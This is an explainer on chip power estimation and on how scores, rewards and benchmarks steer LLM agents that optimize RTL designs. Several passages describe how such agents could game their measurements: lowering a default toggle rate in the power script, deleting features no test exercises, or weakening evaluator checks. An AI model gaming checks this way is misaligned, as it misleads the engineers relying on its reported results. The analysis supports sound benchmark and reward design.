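A chip's power depends on what it is doing, so one circuit can have several correct power figures. Chang, Kim and Shin (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*, estimated the power of an unmodified processor core under three workloads, meaning the sequences of tasks it performs in simulation. The core used 26 microwatts when mostly asleep, 99 in typical use and 192 at full load. A power estimate therefore needs either a workload or an assumption about the chip's activity, while area and static timing analysis need neither.

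### Switching, internal and leakage power

Power tools divide total power into net switching power, cell internal power and cell leakage power, the three parts listed in *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization* (2026). Switching power charges the wires and the cell inputs they drive. Cells use internal power when they switch, partly because their transistors briefly connect the supply to ground. Engineers call these two parts dynamic power. Leakage power is the leakage current times the supply voltage.

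Switching power has a simple formula:

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the total capacitance of the wires and inputs, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity, α, is the average number of times per clock cycle that a signal rises from 0 to 1. Each rise draws a charge of C × V from the supply, which takes C × V² of energy. A fall draws nothing, because it only drains the stored charge to ground.

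Suppose a circuit has an activity of 0.1, a capacitance of 1 nanofarad, a supply of 0.8 volts and a 1 GHz clock:

P = 0.1 × (1 × 10⁻⁹) × 0.8² × (1 × 10⁹) = 0.064 W = 64 mW

With an activity of 0.2, the result for the same circuit is 128 milliwatts. Halving the clock frequency would halve the power but double the time per task, so the switching energy per task would not change.

Studies define activity in two ways. *GPU-Accelerated Gate-Level Time-Based Power Analysis via Event-Density-Aware Partitioning and Kernel Fusion* (2026) counts only changes from 0 to 1, as in the formula above. *DiffPower* (2026) counts every change, or toggle, and halves the total. A toggle rate of 0.2 is therefore an activity of 0.1, and confusing the two causes an error of a factor of two.

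### Where the activity figures come from

The tool can calculate capacitance from the netlist and layout, and the specification usually fixes the voltage and frequency, but activity is harder to obtain.

The quickest method gives every signal the same default toggle rate. In Altera's *Default toggle rate used for remaining signals*, the default for signals other than inputs is 12.5%, or one toggle every eight cycles. Half of these toggles are rises, so the activity is 0.0625 and the example circuit would use 40 milliwatts. This is a rough figure for a design that nobody has simulated, because it assumes that the fastest bit of a counter and a rarely used error flag toggle equally often.

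Statistical propagation, also known as vectorless estimation, starts with probabilities at the inputs and calculates the rest gate by gate. If two independent inputs of an AND gate are each 1 half the time, the output is 1 a quarter of the time. The tool then needs a toggle rate. A common assumption is that a signal's value in one cycle is independent of its value in the previous cycle, which gives this formula for a signal that is 1 with probability p:

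toggle rate = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For the AND gate's output, this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy logic, proves that a signal's true toggle rate can be anywhere from 0 to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. For example, a signal that is 1 half the time might alternate every cycle or change once in a million cycles. The AND gate's output could have any rate from 0 to 0.5, so the estimate of 0.375 is not a safe upper limit.

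Estimates can also be wrong when a tool treats related inputs as independent. An AND gate that receives s and NOT s always outputs 0 once its inputs settle, but such a tool will calculate that it outputs 1 a quarter of the time. *DiffPower* argues that these estimates can still guide an optimizer if they rank the signals correctly by activity.

A simulation recording replaces these assumptions with counts. A VCD file stores every change of every recorded signal, while a SAIF file stores only totals. Antmicro's *Power estimation in OpenROAD using the SAIF wave format in Verilator* (2025) describes how OpenROAD converts the totals into an average activity for each pin.

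The recording can come from RTL simulation, which is fast but does not model gates. *LEAP* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which a tool propagates the recorded register toggles through the netlist's combinational logic. RTL simulation also misses glitches, the extra transitions that occur when a gate's inputs arrive at different times. Microchip's *Activity and Hazards Reports* notes that a gate may switch several times before it settles. In a ripple-carry adder, for example, the upper sum bits can flip back and forth while the carry travels, and each flip uses energy. AMD's *Specifying Switching Activity for Power Analysis* (2025) therefore recommends simulating the finished implementation with full timing instead.

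Even a perfect recording describes only one workload. Chang and colleagues point out that verification testbenches try to exercise as many functions as possible, which is not how people use a chip. In its guide, AMD recommends typical inputs and warns against using tests of errors and rare cases, but elsewhere it recommends recording worst-case activity. Both can be right, because typical activity is suitable for estimating battery life and heavy activity for designing the power supply and cooling.

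### How far early estimates are off

Power estimates vary more between setups than area or delay estimates do. *Alpha-RTL* (2026), a paper on a language model that trains while it optimizes a design, measured the reference circuits from the RTLLM benchmark and compared the results with another group's published figures for the same RTL.

| Measure | Median difference | Designs within 15% |
|---|---|---|
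| Area | 0.6% | 43 of 47 |
| Delay | 8.2% | 39 of 43 |
| Power | 31.3% | 13 of 43 |

For one circuit, two setups gave areas that differed by 0.3%, but power figures of 35,700 and 1,400 microwatts. The paper attributes the power differences mainly to assumptions about activity and reporting, so it gives its own results only as ratios to a reference design measured in the same setup. A ratio removes an error that multiplies both figures equally, but not an error that affects only one of the designs, such as a wrong assumption about a signal the agent has just added.

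Layout also changes the power estimate. *ATLAS* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial tool's power figures before and after layout for two processor designs with over 300,000 cells each. Using activity from the same simulated workloads, the cycle-by-cycle estimates from the netlist differed from the post-layout figures by 26% on average. The error was 2% for registers and 70% for combinational logic, and the netlist estimate left out the clock network, which the tools add during layout.

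These figures exclude memories, which used almost half the total power. Li and colleagues could predict memory power to within 0.5%, so the error for the complete processors would be smaller. They also trained a model on four other designs to predict post-layout power from the netlist, and its error was below 1%. The model took 76 seconds on average, compared with 22 hours for layout and power analysis. It has been tested with only one 40-nanometre library.

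The reference in that comparison was another calculation, not a measurement of a manufactured chip. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (Atienza, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that McPAT, a widely used power model for processors, can differ from measured power by up to 40%. McPAT works from a high-level description of the processor, so this figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of estimates from a finished layout.

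### Peaks, voltage drop and heat

A burst of activity can cause a timing failure even in a block with low average power. Suppose a block uses 20 milliwatts for 990 cycles and 500 milliwatts for the next 10. Its average power is only 24.8 milliwatts, but at 0.8 volts the current jumps from 25 to 625 milliamperes during the burst. If the supply wiring has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the voltage loss rises from 2.5 to 62.5 millivolts, and gates that receive less voltage switch more slowly.

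Antmicro's *peak glitch scoped power estimation with openroad* (2026) finds such peaks by splitting a VCD recording into clock cycles and calculating the power of each one. A SAIF file cannot be used for this because it does not record when signals change. *PowerScope* (2026) states that sign-off of the supply network needs accurate absolute power, not just a correct ranking of two designs, because any error carries over into the voltage and timing results.

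Nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat, so its temperature depends on where it uses power and for how long. A small, busy block can overheat even if the chip's total power is modest. A burst of ten cycles barely warms the block, but minutes of heavy use can overheat it. Atienza and colleagues note that leakage also depends on temperature. A hotter chip leaks more, which heats it further, so a leakage figure calculated at 25 °C may be too low for a chip that runs at 100 °C.

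### Clock gating

The clock rises once per cycle, so its activity is 1, ten times that of the average signal in the first example. A register receives the clock even when its value stays the same. Clock gating saves power by inserting a cell that blocks the clock to a group of registers when they have nothing new to store.

Synthesis tools can insert these cells automatically if the RTL shows when a register should keep its value. The line `q <= d` stores a value every cycle, while `if (en) q <= d` stores one only when the enable signal `en` is 1. An agent can often find such a condition where the original code has none. For example, the upper four bits of an 8-bit counter change only after the lower four have all reached 1, so the agent can split the counter into two registers and clock the upper one once every 16 cycles.

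Clock gating saves power, and the amount depends on the enable signal. In an example group of registers, the clock uses 10 milliwatts without gating, and the gating cell adds 0.5 milliwatts.

| Share of cycles with the enable signal at 1 | Power with gating (mW) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 |
| 50% (a default assumption) | 5.5 |
| 99% | 10.4 |

If a signal's activity isn't specified, Altera's tool assumes the signal is high half the time. For the group in the table, an estimate based on that assumption would miss most of the saving in the first case and show a large saving in the last, where gating increases power. AMD advises users of its tools to specify the activity of clock enable signals if they know it.

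Chang and colleagues built four agents, each with instructions for one clock-gating technique, and accepted an edit only if it passed a formal equivalence check and reduced power without breaking the area and timing limits. Across five designs and three workloads, the agents reduced power by an average of 23.6%, compared with 4.1% for a commercial tool. In an encryption circuit that the agents optimized for idle periods, the same edit saved 59% of power when idle, 43% in typical use and 18% at full load. None of the optimized designs used more power than its original under any of the three workloads.

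Power savings under one workload may not carry over to others. *AUTOGATE* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of clock-gating agents that was also tested on a large commercial design with 13 workloads. When the agents optimized for one workload, dynamic power fell under nine of the 13 and rose under the other four, by up to 10.7%. When they also optimized for a second workload with a different pattern of activity, power fell under 12 of the 13, and the average saving rose from 5.9% to 6.9%. Part of this gain came from the second workload itself, which was one of the four that had become worse.

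*AUTOGATE* reports much larger savings on small circuits, up to 86% for a multiplier. A language model wrote the test inputs for these circuits, and the paper warns that agents can tailor a small design to a specific workload.

### When the power figure mostly repeats the area

Power estimated without recorded activity may add little to the area figure. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.90 between area and estimated power across 60 reference designs, so a linear relationship with area accounts for about four fifths of the variation in estimated power. Bhadra considers this unsurprising because the estimate used cell data without activity from a simulation.

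Area and power would still be somewhat correlated if the estimate used recorded activity, since larger circuits usually have more to switch. But they can also move in opposite directions. In one *AUTOGATE* test, clock gating increased a divider's area by 23% and reduced its dynamic power by 59%. An estimate that assumed uniform activity could easily have shown this edit as increasing power. A score that combines such an estimate with area also partly counts the same saving twice.

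### Lower figures for an unchanged circuit

The choice of workload can lower a power figure more than most design changes. For the processor core at the start of this section, replacing the full-load workload with the idle one reduces the estimate by 86%. A recording can also include idle time by accident. If the core works at full load for 1,000 cycles and then sleeps for 9,000, average power is about 43 microwatts instead of 192. Before reporting an average, *RENESIS* therefore checks whether the circuit halts.

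A faster design can show a lower average power because it finishes its task sooner, which leaves more idle time in a recording of fixed length. Comparing the energy per task avoids this problem.

The estimate can also change when annotations are missing, meaning that the tool finds no recorded activity for some signals. Synthesis renames, merges and removes signals, and an agent's edits may rename more. AMD's tool estimates the activity of signals without annotations from default rates. Suppose the example circuit has a true activity of 0.2 and uses 128 milliwatts. If the signals that account for half its capacitance lose their annotations and the tool assumes an activity of 0.0625 for them, the estimate falls to 84 milliwatts. If the circuit's true activity were below 0.0625, the same fault would raise the estimate.

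Lowering the default rate has a similar effect. Changing it from 12.5% to 5% would cut the estimated switching power by 60% for every signal that uses the default. An agent with access to the power script could make this change in one line, and neither functional tests nor equivalence checking would detect it.

The tool's messages can reveal some of these problems. AMD's *Netlist Element Activity* describes a summary of how many signals matched the recording, ideally all of them. Studies can also help by stating where each figure comes from. *HADES* (Pranav M., 2026) labels every result for a small search chip as a simulation, measurement, model or estimate. The chip's energy figures are estimates.

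## How agents are steered by the measurements

An agent learns about a circuit's area, timing and power only from tool reports. It uses them when choosing its next edit, and which version is kept usually depends on a score calculated from their figures. A badly chosen score can lead an agent to a poor circuit even if every report is accurate.

### From tool report to next edit

RTLScout, the system that shrank a 16-bit floating-point multiplier in an earlier example, evaluates each edit with one tool call, which compiles the code, simulates it, and runs synthesis and timing analysis. Arnold and colleagues list what the agent gets back:

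- any error messages
- the number of failed checks, for example 4,185 out of 18,874,371
- the area, delay and power
- the slowest timing path
- the best result so far

The slowest path shows the agent where to edit next, and a fall in the number of failed checks suggests that a repair is helping. At the end of each run, a separate call to the language model summarizes what worked and what failed, and later runs receive this summary.

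The system in *Alpha-RTL* also gives the model a numerical goal. Its prompt contains a reference design and the previous attempt, each with its measurements, and an instruction to achieve a lower product of area, delay and power than the previous attempt.

### Cooperating agents with a shared memory

VeriAgent, from Wang and colleagues, divides the work among three agents. The first writes the Verilog. The second runs the testbench and condenses the error logs into short descriptions of problems, such as an interface mismatch. Once the design passes, the third runs synthesis and condenses the physical reports in the same way, for example by noting that a path has too many levels of logic. The first agent works with each of the others for at most two rounds.

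A memory manager carries lessons from one task to the next. Each memory consists of a condition and a piece of advice, such as adding a pipeline stage when slack is negative. After a task, the manager drafts new memories from the record of the work, compares them with similar existing ones, and then adds, merges or discards them. Before the next attempt, it picks the three most relevant memories and adds their advice to the prompt, without changing the language model.

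VeriAgent's score is one divided by the product of the three measures:

score = 1 / (delay × area × power)

VeriAgent with Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.54 relative to the reference designs in the RTLLM benchmark. The score fell to 6.54 without the memory, to 5.19 without the memory and tool feedback, and to 3.41 when the third agent was also removed.

Most of the 8.54 score comes from power. On average, delay improved by a factor of 1.4, area by 1.3 and power by 4.6. Some of the power savings are hard to explain by better design. VeriAgent's 3-bit comparator has the same area and delay as the reference, but its reported power is 17 times lower, at 0.30 microwatts instead of 5.26. Ping, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *COEVO*, ran VeriAgent with a different language model and got a comparator with the same area and delay, but its reported power was 5.24 microwatts. A difference in how the tools estimated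 power probably accounts for part of the score.

### Training the model with rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes many designs, each design receives a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write designs like those with high rewards. Chen, Chang and colleagues trained four models of about seven billion parameters this way in *ChipSeek* (2025).

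ChipSeek checks each design's syntax, function and synthesis, in that order. Each check gives a reward of 1 or 0. A design that passes all three receives a further reward for each physical measure, for example:

power reward = reference power / new power

A design that uses half the reference's power gets a reward of 2. If a stage fails, all later rewards are 0, and the system skips the remaining tool runs, which saves time.

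A physical reward has no upper limit, so simply adding it to the others could drown them out. ChipSeek instead compares each reward with those of other designs written for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four designs have power rewards of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best design has an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4. ChipSeek then adds up the advantages (A):

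total = basics + w × A(function) + p₁ × A(power) + p₂ × A(delay) + p₃ × A(area)

The "basics" are output format, syntax and synthesis. Their weights shrink as the model gets better at them, while the weight w is fixed. The three p weights add up to 1 and depend on the prompt, so a request for low power gives power the largest weight.

The trained models' designs had an average energy-delay-area product 0.76 to 0.88 times that of the reference. When Chen and colleagues removed the physical rewards and trained one model only to write correct, synthesizable code, its designs' average rose from 0.81 to 1.91, meaning the circuits were much less efficient.

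ChipSeek trains on 8,453 examples and then writes new designs without further training. The system in *Alpha-RTL* instead trains its model on the single design it has to improve. In each of 100 steps, it picks four earlier attempts, favouring those with high rewards but also trying some it has rarely used. The model writes several new versions of each, and the system scores them and adjusts the model. The adjustment strongly favours the best version in each group, because the aim is one excellent design rather than a good average.

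The reward has three terms:

reward = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × (reference product / new product)

The product is area × delay × power, and evaluation stops at the first failed stage.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles but fails a test | 0.1 |
| Correct, with twice the reference's product | 0.1 + 1 + 5 = 6.1 |
| Correct, with the same product | 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1 |
| Correct, with half the product | 0.1 + 1 + 20 = 21.1 |

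On 44 RTLLM designs, the system reduced the product by 65.1% on average, compared with 26.1% for the best earlier system. The two systems used different language models, so the gap does not measure the effect of the training method alone.

A few individual results look implausibly good. For an 8-bit adder, the reported product of area, delay and power is 1.4% of the reference design's, equivalent to cutting each by about three quarters. *Alpha-RTL* reports that the timing tool gave a delay of zero for a small number of designs, which may explain such results. Without the three lowest ratios, the average reduction in the product is still about 57%.

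The system also improved a unit from the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor with public RTL. The original unit finds the first 1 in a 24-bit number with one long chain of checks. The new version splits the bits into six groups of four, which cut area by 32% and delay by 40%. The product of area and delay fell by 59%, but this was the best of several development runs, and the worst reduced it by about 31%. The new version passed tests on about 1,050 inputs, but there is no proof that it is equivalent to the original. The untrained model wrote no correct version in 3,200 attempts.

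### When a score rewards a broken circuit

*Alpha-RTL*'s formula adds correctness to the physical result, but scoring stops at the first failed stage, so an agent can't trade correctness for a better physical result. Without that rule, a broken circuit with half the reference's product would receive 0.1 + 0 + 20 = 20.1. A correct circuit that matched the reference would receive only 11.1 and would have to cut the product by 47% to catch up.

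A larger weight on correctness would not solve the problem, because the physical term has no upper limit and a small enough broken circuit could outscore a correct one at any fixed weight. With a weight of 100 instead of 1, the correct circuit would receive 110.1, and a broken one would beat it if its product were less than an eleventh of the reference's. A circuit that always outputs 0 needs almost no logic, so its product could be thousands of times smaller than the reference's.

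Partial credit for correctness would create a similar incentive for small omissions. Suppose the function term were the share of tests passed, and an agent deleted a feature that 5% of the tests use. The agent would lose 0.05 points but gain about 0.53 if the deletion made the product just 5% smaller.

Bhadra's GateTruth benchmark gives a design a score of zero if it fails a code check, a simulation, a formal check (for tasks that have one) or its clock target. Bhadra notes that this protection against incorrect designs depends on how thorough the tests are, so an agent could still raise its score by removing a function that no test exercises.

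### Partly correct designs as stepping stones

A strict correctness condition can make the search harder because it rejects a design that fails one test in a hundred just as it rejects one that fails them all. The search may then throw away a good structure because of a small bug. COEVO, built by Ping and colleagues, therefore treats correctness as a matter of degree until the end of the search.

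COEVO keeps a population of ten designs and adds ten new ones in each of ten generations. A language model writes the new designs using one of seven kinds of instruction, such as repairing failed tests, shortening the slowest path or combining two existing designs. The system more often uses the kinds of instruction that have worked well before.

A design's correctness is the share of tests it passes, and it has to reach a threshold that rises over time:

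threshold = 0.25 + 0.75 × (generation / 10)²

The threshold is 0.26 in the first generation, 0.44 in the fifth and 1.00 in the tenth. A partly correct design can pass on a useful structure, but it can't be the final result.

In one run, the task was to design a small circuit that recognizes a sequence of bits. The first generation included a design that passed 86.4% of its tests and was about 20% better than the reference on each physical measure. A requirement to pass every test would have rejected it. In the second generation, a small repair made it fully correct without losing those savings. Later edits replaced its entire structure and brought the power saving to 60%.

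With GPT-5.4-mini, COEVO had a first-attempt success rate of 94.5% on RTLLM. It achieved a better area-delay-power product than every competing system on 37 of 49 designs and tied for best on 6. When Ping and colleagues removed the threshold that limits the tolerance of faulty designs, the number of correct designs fell from 48 to 45.

It is less clear how much the partial credit itself contributed. In another test, Ping and colleagues made correctness a yes-or-no condition and also used a weighted sum in place of COEVO's method of comparing physical results. Outright wins fell from 37 to 26, but either change could have caused the drop. The share of tests passed is also a poor guide to how much work remains. A design that passes 95% of its tests might need one inverted signal corrected, or it might lack a whole multiplier.

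RTLScout combines the two approaches. Its agent sees how many checks failed, which helps with repairs, but the system saves a version as the best only if it passes every check.

### Combining area, delay and power

Correct designs still have to be compared on three physical measures. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three improvement ratios, ranks designs in the same order but is easier to interpret. For example, VeriAgent's score of 8.54 corresponds to a geometric mean improvement of about 2.0 times per measure.

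GateTruth uses a geometric mean with a cap:

m = ∛(reference area / area × reference delay / delay × reference power / power)

score = 100 × min(m, 1.5) / 1.5

A design that matches the reference has m = 1 and scores 66.7. The maximum of 100 requires m = 1.5.

Bhadra describes a lopsided design with a tenth of the reference's area but twice its delay and twice its power. Its geometric mean is ∛(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) = ∛2.5 ≈ 1.36, so it scores 90.5 although two of the three measures are much worse. The cap does not lower this score, because it applies only above 1.5. The table compares this design with a hypothetical one whose area, delay and power are all 20% lower than the reference's.

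| Scoring method | A tenth of the area, double delay and power | 20% less of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the ratios | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Geometric mean | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| GateTruth score | 90.5 | 83.3 |
| GateTruth score with each ratio capped at 1.5 | 48.1 | 83.3 |

The lopsided design wins under the first three methods. Capping each ratio reverses the order. Bhadra names caps as a possible remedy, but GateTruth does not use them. GateTruth's clock condition still limits the problem, because a design with doubled delay scores zero if it misses its clock target.

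COEVO's floating-point multiplier uses 29% less area and 64% less power than the reference, and its product of area, power and delay is the lowest of all the systems compared. However, its delay is 3.47 nanoseconds, up from 2.32 for the reference. It would be too slow for a chip with a 3-nanosecond clock period, where the reference would have worked.

Using a Pareto set avoids having to decide how much of one measure to trade for another. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every design that no other design dominates, so both designs in the table would be in it. COEVO uses this method during its search, with correctness as a fourth measure. Someone still has to choose a final design from the set, and that choice depends on the specification.

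### Evolving the search procedure

The systems described so far follow procedures that people wrote. *Meta-RTL* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve the procedure. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of earlier runs, looked for the cause of repeated failures, changed the program that controls the search, and tried the change on up to five designs. It submitted 16 procedures in total. A cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, used each procedure to edit RTL, with at most 50 tool evaluations and about $6 of model use per design.

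The score is a weighted sum of relative improvements over the original design:

score = 0.50 × WNS gain + 0.35 × TNS gain + 0.15 × area gain − penalty

The penalty is 0.50 if the area grows by more than 10%, and zero otherwise. Growing the area by exactly 10% lowers the score by 0.015 points, which a 3% improvement in WNS recovers. An agent can therefore trade area for timing with little loss of score up to the limit, but any further growth triggers the full penalty.

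This penalty can give a useful intermediate design a poor score. The agent found a version of one controller with a shorter slowest path but 14.2% more area. The best evolved procedure keeps verified versions with different trade-offs, so the agent could return to this one and simplify its output logic. The result was 8.2% smaller than the original, with 18.4% less WNS and 16.1% less TNS, for a score of about 0.16. Further edits raised the score to 0.34. Dr. RTL, which continues from one chosen version at a time, found no improvement for this controller.

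The procedure scored an average of 0.263 on the 20 designs used to develop it, compared with 0.187 for Dr. RTL. On 10 new designs, it scored 0.266 and Dr. RTL scored 0.139. Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write 16 procedures independently, without records of earlier ones, and the best of these scored 0.181 on the development designs. Learning from earlier runs therefore seems to have helped, although they have not repeated the whole evolution to see how much the outcome varies.

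Neither model could change the evaluator, including its timing constraints, equivalence check and scoring formula. This restriction is especially important because a model allowed to rewrite the search program could otherwise raise the score by weakening the checks.

### Changing the design tool

An agent can also improve the software that builds the circuit. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* describes a system that writes documentation for OpenROAD's source code, then uses research papers to plan a change. A coding agent makes the change, compiles the program and runs it on test designs. It tries several ideas with quick, partial runs and fully runs only the most promising ones.

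The system rejects a change if the software no longer builds, a test fails, the layout has new violations of manufacturing rules or WNS worsens by more than a set amount. It accepts any other change only if a combined score for measures such as wire length and timing improves. The agent can edit the parts of OpenROAD that place and resize cells, but not the timing analyser that measures the results.

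One edit to the tool can help many circuits. A change to cell placement shortened the wires in 10 of 12 test cases, by up to 6.0%, and lengthened them in the other two. Another change reduced the effective clock period of four large designs by 1.4% to 10.0%. A third reduced power in all nine test cases, by 1.9% to 19.4%.

### Measures left out of the score

The changes that saved power also slowed the circuits, lengthening the effective clock period by 1.3% to 9.8% in all nine cases. One encryption circuit used 1.9% less power but had a 9.8% longer period, a trade few designers would accept. The goal was lower power, and the rules allowed timing to get somewhat worse.

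RTLScout shows the effect of the goal more directly, because Arnold and colleagues gave the same agent different goals for the same multiplier. The original design had an area of 116 square micrometres and a delay of 1,530 picoseconds. Runs scored only on area reduced it to 84 square micrometres but produced slower circuits, while runs scored only on delay reduced it to 1,134 picoseconds but produced larger circuits.

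The score gives an agent no reason to reject an edit that harms a measure the score leaves out. Meta-RTL's formula has no power term, so a faster circuit gets the same score however much power it uses. Measures outside the score can still improve. The OpenROAD change that shortened wires also improved the clock period and power on average.

None of the formulas in this section includes the number of clock cycles. Suppose an agent replaces a multiplier that gives a result every cycle with one that processes the bits over 16 cycles. If the new circuit has a quarter of the area, half the delay per cycle and a quarter of the power, the product of the three is 32 times better. But each result takes eight times as long, and only a test or specification that limits the number of cycles would rule the design out.

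## How well agents meet the targets in trials

Most of the scores in the previous section measure how much an agent improves a circuit. A chip also has to meet fixed targets, and a circuit is still too slow if an agent removes only 90% of its timing violation. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents reach the target. Each task in TicTacBench starts with a circuit that misses its clock target. In POSTEDA-BENCH, the starting circuit misses a target for clock period, power or area, or has to meet several targets at once.

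### Timing closure after layout

Each of TicTacBench's 30 tasks starts with a correct but slow circuit, such as an adder, a divider or a traffic light controller. Wang and colleagues took the circuits from two existing benchmarks. The agent receives the RTL, the timing constraints and reports that show the timing violation before and after layout. It can compile its code, check equivalence and run timing analysis on the synthesized netlist a limited number of times.

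The agent cannot run place and route, which takes so long in real projects that teams usually limit how often they run it. When the agent submits its final RTL, the benchmark runs the full layout and checks the setup slack.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models, and the table shows four of them. A WNS improvement of 100% would mean the agent removed the whole violation in every task.

| Model | Tasks closed | Average WNS improvement | Area-delay product |
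|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 48.7% | 2.5% worse |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.0% | 55.9% | 11.9% worse |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.3% worse |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23.3% | −1.7% | 9.6% worse |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 also closed about 40% of the tasks, while GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 122B closed fewer.

GPT-5.4 closed 16 of the 30 tasks (53.3%). All eight agents failed to close the same seven tasks (23%). A team that ran all eight agents and kept the best result for each task would have closed the other 23 (77%), but it would have had to run layout on up to eight versions of each circuit.

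DeepSeek V4 Pro removed more of the average violation than GPT-5.4 but closed fewer tasks. This can happen because a task closes only when no violation remains. An agent that removes 80% of the violation in each of two tasks closes neither, while an agent that removes all of it in one task and none in the other closes one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 made larger rewrites, which fixed more circuits completely but created new slow paths in others.

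Many designs that met their timing targets before layout failed them after it. The ranking of the agents also changed, with a different agent in first place. A benchmark that stops at synthesis can therefore overstate how many circuits an agent has fixed and put the wrong agent first.

In the failed runs on a pipelined 64-bit adder, agents tried several similar designs and settled on Verilog's built-in + operator because it looked best before layout. In the successful run, the agent's design calculated the generate and propagate signals first, stored them in registers, and combined them with a Kogge–Stone structure.

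### The cost in area and power

All eight agents made the area-delay product worse, by 7.18% on average. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, at 2.5%. For example, if an agent shortens the effective clock period by 10% but increases the area by 20%, the product rises by 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

That can be a reasonable trade-off for a circuit that would otherwise be unusable. The measure is also somewhat harsh, because TicTacBench gives no credit for speed beyond the target but still counts the area used to achieve it.

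The benchmark also multiplies energy by the square of the delay, which gives speed more weight. The agents improved this figure by 8.83% on average. GLM 5.1 improved it the most, by 13.4%, and GPT-5.4 improved it by 5.5%.

Circuits that meet their timing targets can still differ widely in size and power. Seven of the eight agents closed timing on a 32-bit divider, and all seven count equally toward the closure rate, but their designs ranged from 26,500 to 68,900 cells and from 12 to 306 milliwatts.

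Timing sometimes improved without an increase in cell count or power. In 18 of the 30 tasks, GPT-5.4's version was at least as good as the original on slack, cell count and power, and better on at least one of them. In three tasks, it was worse on at least one of these measures and better on none.

### A multiplier that only one agent fixed

Only GPT-5.4 met the timing target on a pipelined 8-bit multiplier. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers means adding as many as eight shifted copies of one of them. The original circuit does this in stages, the last of which adds four 16-bit partial sums in one clock cycle and stores the total in an output register.

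The failed versions kept this last stage. The worst of them missed its deadline by 1.73 nanoseconds and had 35 setup violations after layout.

GPT-5.4 replaced the output register with two registers, one for the sum of each pair of numbers. The circuit now adds each pair before these registers and adds the two sums after them, so no signal has to pass through the whole four-number addition between registers.

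This is retiming, because the agent moved a row of registers instead of adding one. An extra row after the four-number addition would have delayed the result by a cycle without making the slow stage any faster.

### Why repairs fail

To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues collected complete records of 240 agent runs, one for each combination of model and task. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the tested models, to compare each failed run with the best successful run on the same task. The differences fell into six categories.

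| Skill | Failure |
|---|---|
| Using timing reports | The agent reads the report but does not connect the slow path to the right RTL |
| Designing the circuit | Arithmetic still has too many levels of logic |
| Designing the circuit | Pipeline registers do not split the slow stage, or they create a new one |
| Designing the circuit | Control logic, such as decoding, sits on a slow data path |
| Managing the search | The agent tries only small variations of one idea |
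| Managing the search | The agent accepts a version with too little margin for layout |

Trouble with reports and searching accounted for 77% to 81% of failures among the four weaker agents, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen 3.5 122B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.1. These agents often read a timing report at length and then applied a standard optimization unrelated to the path in it. For the four stronger agents, 71% to 82% of failures were problems with the circuit design itself.

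An accumulator, a circuit that keeps a running total, illustrates the difference. The timing report identified a slow path between two flip-flops by names the synthesis tool had generated. GPT-5.4 traced the path through the accumulator's carry and selector logic and rewrote that part. Other agents made plausible changes to the adder or the control states, but none shortened the path.

In 46.9% of failures, the agent missed at least one structural change, such as a different type of adder or a better position for a register. Many of these agents changed only how the code was written, for example by splitting one addition into several assignments. A synthesis tool may well turn both versions into the same gates.

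The categories depend on a language model's reading of the records, so they are less reliable than the closure rates. The method also lacks a successful run for comparison on the seven tasks that every agent failed, which are presumably the hardest.

### Written procedures

Wang and colleagues turned the six categories into written procedures called TicTacSkill. Before editing, the agent must identify the start and end of the slow path and the lines of RTL that probably produce it. It must also state what a proposed edit would change, such as the number of logic levels, and show that any new register splits the slow stage. If repeated edits leave the slowest path unchanged, the agent must try something else. It must not accept a version that only just meets its timing before layout.

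| Model | Tasks closed without procedures | Tasks closed with procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23.3% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.4 closed only one more task, which could be chance. However, its average WNS improvement rose from 48.7% to 66.4%, so the procedures may have helped with circuits that it still did not close. DeepSeek V4 Flash closed three more tasks and MiniMax four more, but the energy-delay figure for MiniMax's circuits went from 0.7% worse than the original to 7.2% worse.

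The procedures came from failures on the same 30 tasks used to test them, so they may help less on other circuits. TicTacBench's circuits are also small. Each is a single module with at most one clock, and Wang and colleagues left out designs built around memories. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on large chips, where a slow path can cross several modules.

### One target and several targets

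POSTEDA-BENCH, by Liu and colleagues, uses designs of 301 to about 95,000 cells and lets agents change tool settings, constraints and RTL. For most single-target tasks, Liu and colleagues ran OpenROAD with many combinations of settings, used the best result as the target, and then changed one or more settings for the worse. The agent does not know which settings they changed, but the target is certainly reachable because one of their runs reached it.

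Eight models attempted each task five times, usually with at most 16 tool calls per attempt. In the main comparison, Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, had the highest success rate on tasks with one target, at 64.56%. GPT-5 reached 39.42% on the same tasks. The highest rate on tasks with several targets was 20.00%.

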